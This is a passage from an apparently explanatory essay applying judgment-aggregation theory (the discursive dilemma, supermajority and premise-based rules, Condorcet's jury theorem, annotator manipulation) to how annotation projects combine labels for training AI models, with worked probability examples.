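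Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to question. It is odd to ignore an expert's views on productivity and employment when they seem relevant to the GDP forecast. Dietrich and List defend the two conditions on the grounds that if a rule violates either one, someone can gain by misreporting. Under averaging, for example, an expert who thinks the others' forecasts are too low can raise the result by exaggerating. This defence is weaker for annotators who have no stake in the result. For them, the main advantage of handling each question separately is convenience.

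### Which datasets are exposed

Majority labels can contradict each other when a dataset stores a verdict on a whole answer together with labels for its parts, and annotators vote on each separately. They can also conflict when two or more claims jointly entail another. In the ambulance example, the claim that the patient will have to pay something follows from the hospital's fee alone, so the majority labels on those two claims can't conflict if the number of annotators is odd. If the answer adds that the patient will pay only the hospital's fee, that conclusion depends on several claims together, and the majority labels can conflict.

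With an odd number of annotators who all give an answer, a majority can't accept both a claim and its negation. But a negation can still contradict several other claims taken together, as "not c" contradicts p and q. In an even group, a tie leaves no majority for either the claim or its negation.

Unrelated claims, such as one about a shop's founding date and one about the capital of the United States, can't produce this kind of contradiction because any combination of labels is consistent. Storing only p and q also prevents contradictions among the stored labels, since either claim can be true or false whatever the other is, but those labels still imply something about c.

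Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, shows how the choice of claims affects what a group's judgments imply. His example concerns government ministers, but the same applies to the trial. If the project asks only about p and q, the majority labels are "true" and "true", which imply that c is true. If it asks only about p and c, the labels are "true" and "false", which imply that q is false. Both datasets are consistent and come from annotators with the same views, so the people who decide which claims to extract from an answer can change what the labels imply about the trial.

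Dietrich also proved that this sensitivity is hard to avoid. He extended the independence condition to every claim whose truth the labels settle, including claims the project never asked about. For any set with at least two claims that are not trivially related, a rule that meets this stronger condition and always gives complete and consistent results must either follow one person or return the same labels regardless of the votes. Leaving c out of a dataset therefore hides the disagreement. A model trained on the labels for p and q may well combine them and assert c, although most annotators rejected it.

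The problem also affects judgments about whether a model should give an output. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who agree that a model should give an output only if it is both safe and helpful. One considers the output safe but unhelpful, another considers it helpful but unsafe, and the third considers it both safe and helpful. Two of the three therefore judge it safe and two judge it helpful, but two also think the model should not give it. Separate reward models trained on the majority labels for safety and for helpfulness would both score the output highly, while one trained on the majority's overall verdict would give it a low score.

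### How often majorities contradict each other

The theorems prove that contradictions are possible but don't show how common they are. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, built a model to estimate this. A consistent annotator judging the trial can accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. The model gives each of these combinations a probability, the same for every annotator, and assumes that annotators judge independently.

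With three annotators, majority labels are contradictory only if one person accepts both claims, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. These views can fall to the three people in six different orders, so the probability of a contradiction is

6 × P(both) × P(only p) × P(only q).

If all four combinations are equally likely, this is 6 × (1/4)³, or about 9.4 percent. The maximum is about 22 percent, when nobody rejects both claims and the other three combinations are equally likely.

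The probability of a contradiction depends on how accurate the annotators are. If p and q are both true and each annotator judges each claim correctly 80 percent of the time, with errors on one claim unrelated to errors on the other, the probability is 6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 10 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, it falls to about 1 percent. If p is true and q is false, the probability is only about 2.5 percent even at 80 percent accuracy.

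Contradictions are more likely in longer answers, where the verdict depends on more claims. Under the same assumptions, three annotators who are each 80 percent accurate produce contradictory labels in about 20 percent of cases when a verdict depends on three true claims, and in about 33 percent when it depends on five. Contradictions are therefore likely to occur regularly in projects that split answers into many small claims and also collect a vote on the whole answer, unless the annotators are very accurate.

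Adding annotators can make a contradiction more or less likely. List found that with two true claims and accuracy above about 71 percent (the square root of one half), the probability of a contradiction approaches zero as the group grows. With accuracy between 50 and 71 percent, it approaches one, because most annotators judge each claim correctly but fewer than half judge both correctly. If at least one of the claims is false, the probability approaches zero for any accuracy above 50 percent. The group may have to be large before the probability gets close to its limit. In one of List's calculations, 55 percent of annotators accept both claims, 20 percent accept only p and 20 percent accept only q. The probability of a contradiction rises from 13 percent with three annotators to 30 percent with eleven, and falls below 1 percent only in much larger groups.

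Filmus describes a series of results showing that a project gains little by accepting rare contradictions between labels. For claims such as p, q and c, a claim-by-claim rule that is almost always consistent must almost always give the same labels as a rule that is always consistent. The always-consistent rule could require unanimity within a fixed group, or it could return the same labels whatever the annotators think. On any particular item, majority voting in a large, accurate group comes close to the second kind, because nearly every such group would reach the same result.

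These percentages depend on the assumption of independence. However, an annotator who misunderstands the trial report may get both p and q wrong, and one who reads it carefully may get both right. List notes that such dependence makes contradictions much rarer, and that they disappear if each annotator is right about p exactly when they are right about q. His figures are therefore a guide to what makes contradictions likely, not a substitute for counting them in real data. A project that has kept each annotator's judgments can count how often its majority labels break the links between claims.

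## What a labelling project can give up to get consistent labels

To avoid contradictory majority labels, a project has to give up at least one of the other conditions in List and Pettit's theorem. It can leave some claims unlabelled, limit the patterns of judgment it accepts, give some annotators more weight, or let votes on one claim affect the label of another. It can also keep the contradictions. Each option changes what a model trained on the labels learns to assert.

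### Leaving claims without a label

A project can store a label only when a large majority of annotators supports it. Suppose the largest minimal contradiction (a set of claims that can't all be true, though any smaller part of the set could be) contains k claims. If more than (k − 1)/k of the annotators accept each claim, then fewer than 1/k reject any given one. Even if no annotator rejects two of them, those who reject at least one make up less than k × 1/k, or 100 percent, of the group, so at least one annotator accepts all k. This can't happen if every annotator is consistent, so the k claims can't all pass the threshold.

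A lower threshold can let through inconsistent claims. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List, 2006) gives the example of four people who judge p, q, r and "p, q and r are not all true". If each person rejects a different claim and accepts the other three, each claim has 75 percent support, but the four can't all be true.

For p, q and "not c" in the clinical trial example, k is 3, so support must exceed two thirds. With three annotators, this requires unanimity, and the project would store no label for any claim about the trial. For an answer with nine claims plus a verdict on whether all nine are true, k is 10, so support must exceed 90 percent. The table gives the share of true component claims left unlabelled at that threshold if annotators make mistakes independently.

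| Annotators | Votes needed | Unlabelled if each is 80% accurate | Unlabelled if each is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 48% | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 19 | 93% | 26% |
| 100 | 91 | more than 99% | 3% |

In large groups, adding annotators helps only if each is right more than 90 percent of the time. The verdict on the whole answer is even less reliable, because an annotator who is 95 percent accurate on each claim gets all nine claims right only 63 percent of the time. Ten such annotators would unanimously approve a fully correct answer in about 1 percent of cases.

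The threshold can differ between claims. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves that labels are always consistent if, for each minimal contradiction of k claims, the required votes add up to more than n(k − 1), where n is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, and nine component claims plus the overall verdict, the total must exceed 90. The project could require nine votes for each component and all ten for a "false" verdict, for a total of 91. At 95 percent accuracy, this cuts the share of unlabelled components from 40 to 9 percent. But a single annotator who finds nothing wrong with the answer can block a "false" verdict.

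Supermajority labels can also leave out claims that follow logically from the labelled ones. Suppose 100 annotators judge the nine-claim answer, and a different group of nine rejects each claim. Every claim then has 91 percent support, but 81 annotators reject the answer as a whole. The project would store nine "true" labels and no verdict on the whole answer, so a model could learn to state all nine claims without any sign that most annotators found a mistake. If the project inferred the missing verdict from the nine labels, it would record "true", which only 19 annotators accept.

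Requiring unanimity closes this gap because anyone who accepts all nine claims also accepts the verdict, but unanimous agreement is rare. List (2009) reports in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that, among claim-by-claim rules that treat all claims alike and respect unanimous judgments, only the fixed-group unanimity described in the previous section produces labels that are consistent and include everything that follows from them.

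### Limiting the patterns of judgment

Majority labels contradict each other only for some combinations of judgments, so a project might look for groups in which those combinations don't occur. List describes one helpful pattern. Suppose the annotators can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Five annotators who differ only in how much evidence they demand might judge the trial like this:

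| | 1 (strictest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: the trial was randomised | false | true | true | true | true |
| q: deaths fell | false | false | false | true | true |
| c: both are true | false | false | false | true | true |

Any majority here is made up of at least three neighbouring people, counting from one end of the line, so it must include annotator 3. The majority labels are therefore the same as annotator 3's labels, and since those are consistent, the majority labels are too.

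The three annotators in the original example can't stand in such a line. Annotator 3 alone rejects p, annotator 2 alone rejects q, and annotator 1 alone accepts c, so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

Differences in the standard of proof may produce something close to this pattern, but an annotator who is strict about study methods and lenient about death rates can break it. List mentions discussion as one way to make a group's judgments cohesive enough. A project could also remove the annotators or items that don't fit. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that projects get high agreement scores by removing divergent annotators or labels, and then mistake this manufactured consensus for data quality. A model trained on what remains may sound certain about claims that divided the original group.

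### Giving some annotators more weight

As the weighted vote in the previous section showed, giving experts extra weight doesn't reliably produce complete and consistent labels unless one person can outvote everyone else combined. This is called dictatorship. On an annotation project, it means a senior annotator has the final word on every claim, including the ones they get wrong.

Endriss and Fernández point out in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources* (2013) that annotators may respect links between claims that the project's organizers don't know about. Adopting one annotator's full set of labels is then the only way to guarantee that the collective labels respect those links too. But a large crowdsourced project may have no annotator who has labelled everything.

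When labels depend on values as well as facts, choosing how much weight to give each group of stakeholders is also a political decision. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should make this decision democratically.

### Keeping the contradictions

Storing contradictory labels requires no extra work and can be reasonable. If each of nine claims has a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, "true" is the best label for each. But the chance that all nine are true is only 39 percent, so "false" is the best label for the whole answer. These labels are suitable for testing a fact-checker on one claim at a time, but less suitable for training a chatbot, because hard true-or-false labels leave out the probabilities that make the combination reasonable.

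A project can also rule out only the most blatant contradictions. In his paper on supermajorities, List counts a contradiction as more blatant when it takes fewer claims to produce. Accepting a claim and its negation is more blatant than accepting nine claims and denying that all nine are true. A threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions among three or fewer claims, however long the answer is, and a threshold above three quarters prevents those among four or fewer. Either would let the project label more claims than a 90 percent threshold would, but the model could still learn contradictions that involve many claims.

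### Letting votes on one claim affect another

In his review, List considers claim-by-claim independence the most promising condition to relax. Premise-based aggregation relaxes it by using the votes on the components to decide the label of the compound claim. The labels are always consistent if the components are logically independent of one another, and complete if the components also settle every other claim. In the trial, this method labels c "true", which may be correct if annotators judge the components more reliably than the compound claim.

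When it is unclear which claims are the premises, the project can take the claims in a fixed order. Each claim receives its majority label unless the earlier labels already settle it. The order matters:

- With the order p, q, c, the project accepts p and q, so c must be true.
- With the order p, c, q, it accepts p and rejects c, so q must be false.
- With the order q, c, p, it accepts q and rejects c, so p must be false.

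If a project labels sentences in the order they appear in an AI answer, the answer's style will determine which of these results the next model learns, and anyone who controls the order can choose the result. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, roughly speaking, the order stops mattering only when the ordinary vote would have given consistent labels anyway.

Distance-based rules avoid ranking the claims. They consider every consistent set of labels and choose the one that is closest to the annotators' judgments overall. The usual measure of distance is the number of labels on which two sets differ. For the three annotators and the trial, the distances are:

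| Candidate labels for p, q, c | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| true, false, false | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| false, true, false | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| false, false, false | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets of labels tie, and they are the sets the three annotators gave. If the majority labels are already consistent, the rule keeps them. If majorities accept every component but reject the verdict, the rule reverses the label with the narrowest majority. Here all three majorities are two to one, which is why the sets tie. Exact ties are rare in large groups.

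Overturning the narrowest majority can still produce a surprising verdict. Suppose eleven annotators judge the nine-claim answer. Nine of them each reject a different claim, and the other two accept everything. Each claim has a majority of ten to one in its favor, while the whole answer has a majority of nine to two against it. The second majority is narrower, so the rule changes the verdict to "true". A model trained on this label would learn to treat the answer as fully correct, although nine of the eleven annotators found a mistake in it.

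*Scoring rules for judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2012) places these methods in a larger family. Each annotator's judgments give points to the claims, and the rule selects the consistent set with the most points. Giving one point to each accepted claim produces the distance-based rule above. Another version scores a claim by how many labels the annotator would have to change to reject it. For example, annotator 1 can't reject p without also rejecting c, so p gets 2 points from that annotator. The four sets in the table then score 8, 9, 9 and 8. The two sets tied at 9 disagree about p and q, but both make c false.

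A project can also give components and verdicts different weights. With three annotators, c is labelled true if p and q each count slightly more than c, and false if they each count slightly less. What the model learns about c can therefore depend on weights that no annotator chose.

Searching for the best consistent set takes computing power, since nine independent components allow 512 consistent sets and thirty allow more than a billion. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) analyses how hard it is to compute collective judgments under threshold, premise-based and distance-based rules. When an answer has a single verdict on whether all its components are true, a project can skip the search and overturn the narrowest majority.

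### Whether annotators would misreport

Independence protects labels against manipulation. Under premise-based aggregation, annotator 3 rejects c but sees the group accept it. Annotator 3 can make the group reject q, and therefore c, by reporting that q is false while believing it is true. Annotator 3 then agrees with the group's label for c but believes its label for q is wrong.

Dietrich and List (2026) define a person as having an opportunity to manipulate when the collective answer to a question differs from their sincere answer and they could move the collective answer closer to it by misreporting. They prove in Theorem 2 that a rule that accepts every combination of consistent judgments can rule out manipulation only if it treats each question independently. The defence of independence described earlier rests on this result.

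Theorem 3 combines this result with the impossibility theorem from the previous section. When three or more questions are jointly linked, no rule that accepts every consistent input can do all four of these things: prevent manipulation, always give consistent answers, treat annotators alike, and stay neutral between two opposing camps. Taking the median of each answer prevents manipulation but can produce inconsistent answers. Premise-based labels are consistent, but annotators can manipulate them.

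Annotators who have an opportunity to manipulate the result may not have a motive, however. Dietrich and List note that people's behaviour depends on what they know about the other judgments and on whether they care about being truthful. An annotator who is paid per item, works alone and doesn't know the aggregation rule has little reason to misreport one label to influence another, and is more likely to rush.

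In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss consider three motives an annotator might have and examine whether honesty is the annotator's best choice if everyone else is honest. Their model has two independent premises and a conclusion that is true if both premises are, and it uses the most accurate aggregation rule for that case.

- **Getting the right answer.** Honesty is always best, even for someone who knows the other judgments.
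- **Agreeing with the group.** This is the motive of people whose pay depends on agreement. Honesty is best if they can't see the other judgments, but someone who can see them may gain by copying.
- **Making the group agree with one's private opinion.** Honesty is best if the project decides which premises each person judges. If people choose for themselves, they may gain by misreporting or by withholding a judgment.

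Hiding other people's labels and assigning the claims therefore removes the incentive to lie in this model, so an ordinary paid project can reasonably give up independence. Giving it up is riskier if companies, political campaigners or anonymous users can judge claims that affect them.

Manipulation is also a concern when developers train a model directly on preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are open to it. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case eliminate almost all the benefit that training could have achieved.

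Labellers can exaggerate how strongly they favour an answer, for example by choosing it every time when they prefer it only 60 percent of the time. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), if labellers can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly, training approaches an issue-by-issue vote in which they gain nothing by lying.

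### What happened on real annotations

Endriss and Fernández reject independence for a different reason, which is that an annotator's other labels contain useful information. Someone who answers "yes" to almost everything provides little evidence with another "yes". Endriss and Fernández tested this idea on 800 pairs of texts from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers had judged whether the second text in each pair follows from the first, for example whether "Peugeot manufactures cars" follows from a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory. Each pair had ten of these labels and a reference label for comparison.

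The bias-correcting rules give less weight to an annotator's habitual answer. In the simplest version, if someone answers "no" 80 percent of the time, each "no" gets a weight of 0.2 and each "yes" a weight of 0.8. Two other versions also account for how common each answer is across the group.

A greedy consensus rule first fixes the label of the item with the strongest majority. It then drops every annotator who disagrees with more than a set number of the labels fixed so far, and repeats these steps with the remaining annotators.

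| Rule | Agreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|
| Majority, with ties counted as "yes" | 87.5% |
| Majority, with ties counted as "no" | 91.9% |
| Bias-correcting rules (three versions) | 90.8% to 91.5% |
| Greedy consensus, no disagreement allowed | 86.6% |
| Greedy consensus, up to 15 disagreements allowed | 92.5% |

The crowdworkers split five to five on 65 items, and the majority rule averages 89.7 percent when those ties are broken at random. All three bias-correcting rules beat that average and produced no ties. The strict version of greedy consensus kept 46 of the 164 annotators and did worse than majority voting, while the lenient version kept 156 and did best. Removing a few outliers therefore seems more useful than requiring the group to agree about everything.

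The improvements are small. The best rule matched about 22 more reference labels than majority voting with random ties, and only about five more than majority voting with ties counted as "no". Endriss and Fernández tried a range of limits for greedy consensus and reported two as examples. A team without reference labels wouldn't have known that 15 was a good limit. Endriss and Fernández didn't test distance-based rules, because the items had no interesting links between them. The experiment supports using information from other items to improve accuracy, but provides no evidence about which method of repairing contradictions works best.

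### When annotators see only some of the claims

Of the 164 annotators in that dataset, 124 labelled only 20 items each, and one labelled all 800. This makes bias hard to measure, because someone who answers "yes" on 14 of 20 items may have a bias or may have seen more items for which "yes" was correct.

Partial views cause a more serious problem for linked claims, because the supermajority guarantee depends on at least one person belonging to every majority. Suppose one team judges only p, another only q and a third only c. If the first two teams unanimously accept their claims and the third unanimously rejects c, the labels are contradictory even though each has 100 percent support and no annotator was inconsistent. A project that relies on thresholds should therefore have the same people judge all the linked claims in an answer.

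That may make each judgment less accurate, since people have to divide their time and attention among more claims. Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that people who judge one premise are right more often than people who judge both. They prove that the most accurate rule takes a weighted vote on each premise and derives the conclusion. An annotator who is right with probability a has the weight

log( a / (1 − a) ).

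Suppose a specialist checks only p, whether the trial was randomised, and answers "true", while two other annotators check both p and q and answer "false" for p. If the specialist is 90 percent accurate and the others are 70 percent accurate, "true" gets a weight of 2.20 and "false" gets about 0.85 from each annotator, or 1.69 in total, so p is labelled "true". If the specialist is only 80 percent accurate, the weight for "true" falls to 1.39 and p is labelled "false". Either way, the project derives c from the results for p and q, so the labels for all three are consistent even though the annotators judged different claims.

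## Voting on the parts or on the verdict: which finds the truth more often

Deriving the label for c from the votes on p and q keeps the three labels consistent, but they can still be false. Whether the trial was randomised is a matter of fact, so another way to compare the methods is by how often they give the right answer. Which method is right more often depends on how accurate the annotators are, how many there are and how often the claims they judge are true.

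### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of annotators, n, judge a single claim, and each is right with probability a. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. If a is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. With a = 0.7, it is 78 percent for three annotators and 92 percent for eleven.

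The theorem assumes that all annotators are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. Equal accuracy matters least. Dietrich and List note that very large groups still find the truth if their average accuracy is above one half.

Independence is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other still make the same errors if they rely on the same evidence. Annotators do this when a project gives them all the same web pages. Their errors may be independent for any given set of pages, but some sets are misleading, and most annotators will be wrong on those. Suppose annotators are 70 percent accurate on nine claims out of ten and 30 percent accurate on the tenth, because its pages mislead them. A majority of three is then right 73 percent of the time,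 and adding annotators can never raise this above 90 percent.

### A verdict that depends on two claims

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz applied Condorcet's theorem to a university committee that grants tenure only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research. The clinical trial example has the same structure, since c ("the trial was randomised and deaths fell") is true only if p and q are both true. In their model, the two premises are independent and equally likely to be true. Annotators are equally accurate on both premises, whether the premises are true or false, and an error on one premise makes an error on the other no more likely.

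Take three annotators who are each right about a premise with probability 0.7, and suppose each premise is true half the time. The majority is right about any one premise with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Under premise-based aggregation, the chance that c gets the right label depends on which premises are true:

- **Both true.** The majority must be right about both, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615.
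- **One true.** The label is wrong only if the project accepts both premises, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.831.
- **Neither true.** The label is wrong only if the majority is wrong twice, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.216² = 0.953.

The accuracy of conclusion-based aggregation depends on how often a single annotator is right about c. This is 0.7² = 0.49 if both premises are true, 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 if one is, and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if neither is. Putting each number into Condorcet's formula gives the probability that a majority of three is right.

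| Which premises are true | How often this happens | Premise-based label for c is right | Conclusion-based label for c is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one | 50% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 25% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Overall | | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The two methods label c almost equally well, but they differ in how often the reasons behind the label are also right. Under premise-based aggregation, the majorities are right about both premises 61.5 percent of the time (0.784²). Under conclusion-based aggregation, at least two of the three annotators must each be right about both premises. Each annotator has a 0.49 probability of being right about both, so this happens 48.5 percent of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise-based aggregation always does better on this measure, because whenever most annotators are right about both premises, the majority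 on each premise is also right.

The remaining correct labels for c are right by luck. If the trial was randomised but deaths did not fall, an annotator who gets both facts backwards still correctly rejects c. This does no harm if developers use only the verdict. But if they also rewrite the sentence that annotators blamed, they may remove a true statement and keep the false one, and a model that imitates the rewritten answer will repeat the error.

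### When voting on the verdict does better

If a majority of annotators accepts c, that same majority accepts both premises, so each premise also has a majority. Conclusion-based aggregation therefore never accepts a verdict that premise-based aggregation rejects. It labels verdicts "true" less often, which helps when the verdict is usually false. The next table keeps three annotators at 70 percent accuracy and varies how often each premise is true. The last column shows the results of labeling every verdict "false", whatever the annotators say.

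| Each premise is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 87.1% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| 50% of the time | 80.7% | 80.9% | 75.0% |
| 70% of the time | 73.6% | 69.8% | 51.0% |
| 90% of the time | 65.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that conclusion-based aggregation tends to do better with small groups, inaccurate annotators and premises that are seldom true. All three conditions leave more room for people to reach the truth about c by mistake, which can happen only when c is false. With premises that are true half the time, conclusion-based aggregation leads by 73 to 71 percent when accuracy is lowered to 60 percent, while premise-based aggregation leads by 90 to 89 percent when accuracy is raised to 80 percent.

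These wins may mean little, as the last column shows. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List objects to summarising accuracy in one figure, because a medical test that always comes back negative scores well when the disease is rare. In the top row, the project that always answers "false" scores higher than both methods, but a reward model trained on that project's labels would learn nothing about which answers are correct.

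List prefers to measure separately how often a method accepts true verdicts and how often it rejects false ones. Alabert and Farré (2018) make this comparison in *The doctrinal paradox*, measuring wrongful acceptance when one premise is true and the other false, the case where it happens most. In their worked example, premise-based aggregation accepts 17 percent of these false verdicts and rejects 39 percent of true ones. Conclusion-based aggregation accepts 11 percent and rejects 51 percent. Alabert and Farré prove that premise-based aggregation is better when both kinds of error count equally, for every group with an odd number of members, three or more, and every accuracy above one half.

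A project may consider it worse to accept a falsehood than to reject a truth. With three annotators, conclusion-based aggregation does better only if wrongful acceptance's share of the two errors' combined weight is greater than the annotators' accuracy. At 70 percent accuracy, a wrongful acceptance must count more than 7/3 times as much as a wrongful rejection. A project checking medical advice might well accept that ratio, but its model would then train on labels that mark about half of the true verdicts "false". In larger groups, the ratio must be even higher.

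### What happens in large groups

Adding annotators makes premise-based labels more accurate but can make conclusion-based labels worse. When p and q are both true, an annotator with accuracy a accepts both with probability a², which is below one half if a is between 0.5 and about 0.707. Each annotator is then more likely to reject c than to accept it, so adding annotators makes it more likely that the majority will wrongly reject c.

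At 65 percent accuracy, for example, a single annotator accepts a true conjunction c 42 percent of the time. Three annotators voting on c accept it 38 percent of the time, and 101 annotators accept it about 6 percent of the time. If the 101 annotators vote on p and q separately, they accept both more than 99 percent of the time.

With more premises, annotators need to be more accurate to avoid this. The threshold is 79 percent accuracy for three premises, 87 percent for five and 93 percent for nine. Below it, a large group voting on whole answers will reject nearly every entirely correct answer. Rewarding a model with these labels would create an incentive to make fewer claims per answer, even if the dropped claims were true.

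List also describes a case in which voting on the verdict does better. Suppose 60 percent of a space agency's experts think a shuttle is unsafe but don't know which part is faulty. If their suspicions are spread over many parts, no part gets a majority against it. Voting on the parts would then declare the shuttle safe, while a vote on the whole shuttle would probably stop the launch. Annotators can be in the same position if an answer's conclusion seems wrong to them but they can't tell which claim led to it. Their general suspicion leads them to look for one claim to blame, which violates the Bovens and Rabinowicz model's assumption that they judge the premises independently.

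### Rules between the two methods

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, compared both methods with the distance-based rule, which picks the consistent set of labels closest to the annotators' judgments. They treat all three as versions of one rule that gives the verdict a weight v relative to each premise. Premise-based aggregation has v = 0, the usual distance-based rule has v = 1, and conclusion-based aggregation is the limit as v grows without bound. When both premises are true, a very large group accepts the verdict if

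(2a − 1) + v(2a² − 1) > 0.

This requires accuracy a above 0.5 when v = 0, above about 0.618 when v = 1 (where the condition becomes a + a² > 1), and above 0.707 when v is very large.

Hartmann and colleagues also calculated results for groups of up to about 40 people. If annotators were more than about 75 percent accurate, the method made little difference. With less accurate annotators, premise-based aggregation did best when premises were usually true (70 percent of the time). It did worse than the other two methods when premises were usually false and the group was small. Hartmann and colleagues therefore suggest the distance-based rule for small groups whose competence is in doubt.

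That advice doesn't help a project with only three or five annotators. Alabert and Farré study a rule that accepts c only if the people who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. The rule is equivalent to the distance-based rule with ties counted as "false", and for three or five annotators it always gives the same verdict as conclusion-based aggregation. With three annotators, any v other than 1 gives the verdict of one method or the other, so there is no middle position.

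When the annotators' accuracy and how often premises are true are both known, calculating the probability of c directly can do better than all these rules. In the original disagreement about the trial, two of the three annotators accept p and two accept q. If accuracy is 70 percent and premises are true half the time, each premise is 70 percent likely to be true, and c is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent likely. The best label for c is then "false", even though the best label for each premise is "true". Across all possible patterns of votes, this method labels c correctly 80.93 percent of the time, compared with 80.87 percent for conclusion-based and 80.73 percent for premise-based aggregation.

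The calculation uses only the number of votes for each premise because, under the model's assumptions, the number of people who accept c adds no information. The method depends heavily on its inputs. Hartmann and colleagues point out that if a project wrongly sets accuracy at 50 percent, even a unanimous vote changes nothing, and if it sets accuracy below that, the method counts each vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

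### Getting every claim right

Sometimes a project needs correct labels for the premises as well as the verdict, for instance when it rewards a model claim by claim. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, prove that premise-based aggregation is then the best method within a large class. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The premises are logically independent of one another, and together they settle the verdict.
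- All annotators have the same accuracy, above one half, on every premise, whether it is true or false.
- Judgments are independent across annotators and across premises, and each annotator's own judgments are consistent.
- The competing rules are unbiased, meaning that they treat each premise and its negation alike.

The proof first shows that an unbiased rule is equally reliable whichever premises are true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout changes nothing else. How often premises are true therefore doesn't affect the rule's reliability, so it is enough to find the best rule for the case where every combination of true and false premises is equally likely. In that case, the most probable combination gives each premise its majority label, which is what premise-based aggregation chooses.

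This result is compatible with the calculation that favoured labelling c "false". With votes of two to one for each premise, there is a 49 percent chance that p and q are both true, a 21 percent chance that only p is true, a 21 percent chance that only q is true and a 9 percent chance that neither is. "Both true" is the most likely combination, but the three combinations that make c false add up to 51 percent. The better label for c depends on whether the goal is the most likely complete set of labels or the most likely verdict.

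Hartmann and Sprenger also think the earlier comparison on right reasons is unfair to the alternative, because it counts a case as a failure whenever no complete set of judgments has a majority. They prefer to compare premise-based aggregation with a rule that adopts the most common complete set of judgments and breaks ties in favour of the first annotator on the list. In the worked example, that rule gets everything right 57 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for premise-based aggregation. They say the advantage is often small and that premise-based labels may match the views of only a few annotators.

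The theorem covers only unbiased rules, so it leaves out rules that use information about how often claims are true. This matters for AI answers. If 95 percent of a model's claims are true, a project could label every claim "true" without asking anyone and get both premises right 90 percent of the time, though such labels would be useless for finding the model's errors.

### When everyone rejects the verdict

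Premise-based aggregation can accept a verdict that every annotator rejects. Suppose five annotators check an answer with five claims, and each rejects a different claim. Four of the five annotators accept each claim, so the project labels the whole answer "true", although all five think it contains an error. A model trained on this label would learn to give that answer without qualification.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, calls this the Paretian dilemma, after the economic principle that a group should not overrule a unanimous preference. In his example, three judges would all refuse compensation, but majority votes on the three conditions for it award it. The three employees who all rejected the pay sacrifice fit the same pattern.

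When a verdict requires every claim to be true, a supermajority threshold for each claim prevents the vote from passing an answer that every annotator fails, although with five claims and five annotators that threshold amounts to unanimity. This fix doesn't work for every kind of verdict. Suppose an answer passes if it meets at least three of four criteria. The first annotator accepts only criteria A and B, the second only B and C, and the third only A and C. All three annotators fail the answer, but A, B and C each have a majority, so voting on each criterion passes it. Nehring proves that for verdicts of this kind with four or more criteria, every method that votes on each criterion separately can overrule a unanimous verdict, unless it lets one person decide everything.

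One reply is that the annotators agree on the verdict for incompatible reasons. Each of the five rejects the answer because of a different claim, which the other four accept. Nehring argues that if the evidence for each claim is separate, the annotators' views on the claims already contain everything they know about the verdict, so their agreement on it should carry no extra weight. He would still respect unanimity when people are deciding about their own interests, such as whether to invest their own money. Unanimity has less force when they are deciding on someone else's behalf, which is closer to an annotator's position.

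The reply is sound if annotators judge each claim independently and are accurate enough. If they are 70 percent accurate and each claim is as likely to be true as false before the vote, a claim that wins four votes to one is about 92.7 percent likely to be true. The probability that all five claims are true is then 0.927⁵, or about 68 percent, so the project is right to overrule its annotators. At 60 percent accuracy, with the same votes, each claim is only 77 percent likely to be true and the whole answer 27 percent likely. Premise-based aggregation labels the answer "true" in both cases because it uses only the majority verdict on each claim.

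The reply fails if the annotators can sense an error but can't locate it, like the experts on the space shuttle. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be fully correct or to contain one false claim. Each annotator flags one claim, chosen at random, in 40 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of flawed ones. Five flags on five different claims are then (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely if the answer is flawed. The probability of an error is therefore 88 percent, although the votes are the same as before.

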